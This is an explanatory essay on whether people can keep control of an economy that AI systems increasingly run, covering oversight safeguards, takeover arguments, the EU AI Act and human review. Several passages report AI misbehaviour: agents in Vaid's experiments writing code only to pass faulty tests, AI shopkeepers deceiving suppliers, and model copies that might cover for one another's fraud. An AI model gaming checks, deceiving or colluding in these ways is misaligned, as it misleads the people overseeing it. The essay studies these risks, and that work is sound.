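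Economists study delegation of this kind as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, delegates to an agent, such as a chief executive, who may have other aims and usually knows more about the work. Owners and voters have found ways to handle this problem, but they developed those methods for human managers.

### Control without doing the work

If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, as Chin and colleagues define it, people can delegate a great deal of work and stay in control. In their account, whoever sets the goals can be completely separate from the system that pursues them. People can also steer a system indirectly, through constraints and incentives, so a shareholder who has never visited a factory can share in controlling it.

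Under this definition, people also don't control an outcome that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, or one they got by luck. So living well in an automated economy wouldn't show that people controlled it. A better test is whether the economy would change direction if people changed their minds, for example whether cities would get quieter if voters decided they wanted that more than faster deliveries.

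Owners and voters rely on at least five things to pass that test: clear goals, visible results, the power to replace managers, rivals who expose failure, and courts.

Shareholders have an unusually clear goal, since most of them want the company to make money, whereas voters want many things at once and disagree about them. When instructions are vague, common sense and fear of dismissal guide human managers. An AI system might follow precise instructions more faithfully, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that designers can specify an objective incompletely, and that a system can exploit loopholes to score well without doing what the designers wanted. In Andon Labs' simulation, AI shopkeepers deceived their suppliers while pursuing a clear goal.

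Results are useful only if owners learn the truth about them. Enron's managers hid billions of dollars of debt while its auditors approved the accounts, until the company collapsed in 2001. Large frauds are hard to keep secret because they usually involve many people, any of whom might talk. Managers that were all copies of one AI model might all be unwilling to expose a fraud. But owners could have another system read every message an AI manager sent, which few human executives would accept.

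Of the powers people hold over managers, the power to replace them may survive best when the managers are AI systems. Dismissing an AI system requires no severance pay, and a firm can test a replacement on last year's decisions before putting it in charge. But the replacement may have the same faults if a few developers train all the candidates in similar ways. A firm that depends on one supplier may also find it hard to switch.

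Rivals also help, because opposition parties and competing managers gain by exposing mistakes. AI systems from competing developers could do the same, but shared blind spots would make them less useful. Suppose an AI manager makes a serious mistake in 1% of its decisions and an independent checker misses a tenth of those mistakes. Then 0.1% of decisions contain an uncaught mistake. If half the mistakes are ones that neither system can recognise, and the checker still misses a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 0.55%.

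Courts can imprison a dishonest manager but not a program, so they have to act on the people and companies behind it, which they can do when the facts are clear. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a discount. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Chin and colleagues warn that people can use AI to overwhelm courts with fake evidence, which would weaken the courts even if no AI system gained any power.

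Owners and voters had problems with all five before AI. AI adds the danger that the safeguards could fail together. If the same few models run a company, write its accounts, audit them and draft the lawsuits against it, one shared flaw could affect every step.

### Managing the machines as a job

Some researchers expect people to stay in control by making control a larger part of their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, with people and organisations keeping most of the control and a growing share of jobs consisting of controlling AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares these workers to crane operators, who stay in control while a machine does the heavy lifting.

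Narayanan's main example is software engineering. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver a product they take responsibility for. AI is shortening the middle stage, which was only about a third of the work. Even if that stage took no time, the same engineers would produce only about 50% more. Narayanan thinks the other two stages may be growing.

He also thinks AI isn't reliable enough to work alone when the stakes are high. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically in his team's tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can safely give it those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably on any task, someone has to check everything.

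This describes 2026 well, but it makes human control depend partly on AI's weaknesses. Once errors become rare, firms have a reason to stop paying people to check. The crane comparison is also limited, because people don't use cranes to decide what to build. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what will be left for people once machines replace brain power as they replaced muscle. Narayanan accepts that AI systems able to improve themselves could eventually change the situation, but he doubts that any lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

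The economist Patrick Francois gives a reason for human work that doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, imagines machines that do all production and invention better than people. He argues that managing them would still take an enormous amount of human work:

1. People give the machines goals that reflect what they know and value at the time.
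2. Their knowledge and values then change.
3. The machines can't decide whether to replace their goals, because they would judge the question by the old ones.
4. People therefore have to find out what the machines are doing, explain it to other citizens, agree on new goals and put them into effect.

In his example, a society tells its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare. By 2050 people have learned more about animals' brains and want to protect other mammals too. Nobody made a mistake in 2035, but someone still has to notice that the machines are doing things people no longer accept.

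No formula could settle such questions in advance. Francois cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A society therefore has to keep arguing about its goals, which Francois considers a job for people "almost by definition".

Francois makes a strong case that people would need to explain an automated economy to its citizens, but a weaker case that they would do it. The work would earn no single company much money, and he expects the most of it in societies that give everyone a say. An autocrat could leave it to a few officials. Francois also assumes that people have working fail-safes against machines that pursue harmful goals. Without them, machines might keep pursuing goals from 2035 even if people chose different ones in 2050.

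### Machines that make too many machines

AI systems could serve people badly even if nobody gave them a harmful goal and they never resisted an order. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, shows how ordinary markets might spread such systems. In its model, each firm runs a machine controlled by AI software. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, so they can always unplug it. The software decides what to do with the machine's output. It first makes a set number of new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and turns whatever is left into goods for people.

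When this economy works well, each machine makes exactly one replacement for itself. Then a copying error creates a few "greedy" machines that make slightly more than one. If buyers can tell exactly which machines these are, their price can fall to zero. Running them then loses money, so firms cut their electricity and the greedy machines die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the greedy ones get as much electricity as the others and multiply until machines make only machines and people get nothing.

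Ely and Szentes prove that, surprisingly, people still get nothing in the only stable outcome when buyers can measure how many copies a machine made, but not perfectly. This is true however small the measurement error is.

For example, suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, and small errors are more common than large ones. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so buyers can be sure a machine is greedy only if its measured number is above 1.1. When that happens, they scrap all its copies.

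| Copies a machine makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Buyers eliminate the very greedy machines, but the slightly greedy ones are so hard to catch that they spread.

They spread slowly, though. At 0.5% a generation, it would take about 2,800 generations for one greedy machine in a million to become as common as the ordinary kind. A measurement ten times as accurate wouldn't stop the spread, but in this example it would slow the fastest-spreading kind by a factor of about a hundred.

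The proof also requires the probability of a measurement error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5% of the time, and its numbers would shrink by 4% a generation. People in the model also can't rewrite the software, whereas real developers replace their AI models every few months.

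The model is therefore weak evidence that people will end up with nothing. It is better evidence that markets may remove obvious faults while letting subtle ones spread, if the subtle ones help a system win customers or copy itself. For example, slight flattery of users might spread among chatbots this way.

### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour by seeing one another's work, without any change to their software. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct answer could pass. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

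Among agents running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they worked in teams and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

Rejecting a cheat often didn't stop agents that had seen it from cheating too. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those attempts went on to cheat. Seeing a cheat could also affect an agent's later work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

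Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before anyone had approved the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Results differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

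These experiments put agents in an unusual position because honest work always failed. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. People also behave badly under similar pressure. Between 2011 and 2016, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission, largely to meet sales targets.

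If people use AI to control other AI, the checker needs some separation from the agents it checks. Developers also can't judge whether a team of agents is honest by testing each agent alone. Monitoring is getting harder as models become able to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

### How much power would AI systems need?

The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most extreme outcomes, such as the disempowerment of humanity, require much more than AI systems becoming powerful. He distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, since money and resources help with almost any goal. One party can gain that kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich, but patients also become able to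 do more.

AI systems could still disempower people in three ways. In Bales's terms, they could dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate people by taking away what they need to build good lives, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving it with little influence over where civilisation goes. One of these can happen without the others. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to humans, people might live well and still have no say over most of civilisation.

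The radical versions mostly depend on AI systems having very broad goals. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for all the world's resources, while one that advises on a single share trade within the next minute needs few of them.

Lasting domination would require more. AI systems would have to be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour was useless to them and human resistance harmless, a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Force would also have to work better than trade, and countries often find that it doesn't. Bales considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative and thinks people should be sceptical of an AI takeover, though he regards the question as unsettled.

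This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that people will be powerless just because AI will be powerful. It is less effective against the economic argument. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power. He sets aside a world that has become too complex for people to shape, and the combined effect of many systems with modest goals. Those are the cases that matter most if firms hand over work one task at a time. In Ely and Szentes's model, no machine has broad goals or overpowers anyone, yet people end up with nothing.

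### What the law requires

The most developed legal duty to keep people in charge of AI is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much;
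- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, such as by their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying them came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, an official EU statement published by the EEAS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules*. By the time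 the rules apply, firms may already have arranged their work around systems that nobody designed for oversight.

The duty is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from particular systems, which is a narrower purpose than keeping people in control of the economy. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing what a company should invest in, although such choices help determine what everyone else works on.

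Some specialists worry that the EU AI Act will encourage false confidence in human oversight. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one specialist who says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

### Authority or blame?

A person can be legally responsible for an AI system without being able to control it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame the way the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

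In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Investigators also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive during long hours of watching a car drive itself. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, so she wasn't just a scapegoat, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

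The AI Act is meant to prevent purely nominal oversight. Organisations that use high-risk AI must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. But the law sets no minimum time for each decision. Suppose an official has to review 200 AI recommendations on welfare claims in an eight-hour day. She has full formal authority to reject any of them, but she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and her manager may complain if she rejects many.

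Her employer could test whether that authority is real by secretly adding 20 faulty recommendations a month and counting how many she catches. Counting how often she disagrees with the AI wouldn't show this, since she might approve nearly everything because nearly everything is right. Her approval means something if she catches 18 of the faulty recommendations, but if she catches only two, it mostly determines who will take the blame. In that case, the employer should give her more time or better information, or admit that the AI is making the decisions.

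People can also have real authority over individual cases without controlling the policy behind them. An official who can reverse one refusal may have no power over the savings target that makes the system refuse so many claims. If nobody else can change that target either, the policy is outside human control. A company director has the same limited control if they can reject any proposal from an AI manager but can't tell what the company would do instead.

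### Limits on what AI systems can do

Supervisors don't have to catch everything if firms limit the damage AI systems can do. Tomašev and colleagues recommend basing controls on the task, especially on how easily someone can verify the result and undo it. An AI agent can safely draft an email without permission because a person can delete the draft, but sending it can't be undone. Software can check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human review. These controls would focus people's limited attention on the decisions where they can do the most good.

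Long chains of delegation need extra care. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. Suppose a food company tells one AI agent to cut costs by 10%. That agent tells a second to find cheaper transport, and the second books a lorry with no refrigeration. Each instruction is acceptable on its own, but the food spoils. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build agents that stop and question such requests, or ask a person. Claude's reports of the faulty test suggest that this is possible, though an agent that questions too much will lose customers to one that does the work without asking.

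Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task and having emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They argue that even perfectly aligned systems would need these limits, because software can still malfunction. They warn that economic pressure will push firms to grant wider permissions, and that advanced systems might manipulate people into doing so. Limits that one user can remove with a click would therefore offer little protection.

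### Who owns the machines?

Limits like these serve whoever sets them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that a fixation on controlling AI can distract from the older problem of controlling powerful people, and asks "who controls those who control the AI". He describes a possible future in which a few companies dominate the world economy and could harm a whole country by cutting off its access to essential AI, much as a national strike would. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and sees competition policy as a critical tool for preventing it.

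Francois proposes sharing the machines more directly, through national ownership. Governments now have a reason not to tax inventors too heavily, because inventors might stop inventing. He argues that this reason disappears once machines do all the inventing, so a country could then share out the machines' income without slowing growth. He expects the owners to resist. The countries that lead in AI may also be badly prepared for this change, because they got ahead partly by letting inventors keep their profits.

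Each proposal has a drawback for human control. Breaking up dominant companies would limit their owners' power, but it would also increase the competition that pushes firms to drop human checks. National ownership would spread the income, but it would also put every machine under the government's control, which is dangerous if citizens can't remove that government. A share of the income also doesn't bring much influence by itself. One citizen among 300 million equal owners would have almost no say, so the owners would need representatives with the time and knowledge to question what the machines were doing.

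### Keeping people in practice

People can credibly threaten to take work back only if some of them still know how to do it. A firm could preserve the skills by giving people a random share of the real work. For the customs firm that pays $5 for an AI declaration and $60 for a human one, having people prepare one in 20 from scratch would add $2.75 to the average cost per declaration.

Besides a fallback, the firm would get a regular comparison between AI and human work, and experienced people who could judge whether the AI was drifting. These people couldn't take over all the work overnight, but they could train others. The arrangement would cost far more in work where AI was thousands of times faster, and it would be impossible where people had never been able to do the job.

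The firm would also be at a disadvantage to any competitor that saved the $2.75. Insurers might cover part of the difference by charging lower premiums to firms that can operate without AI. Otherwise, firms would probably keep people in practice only if a regulator required all of them to.
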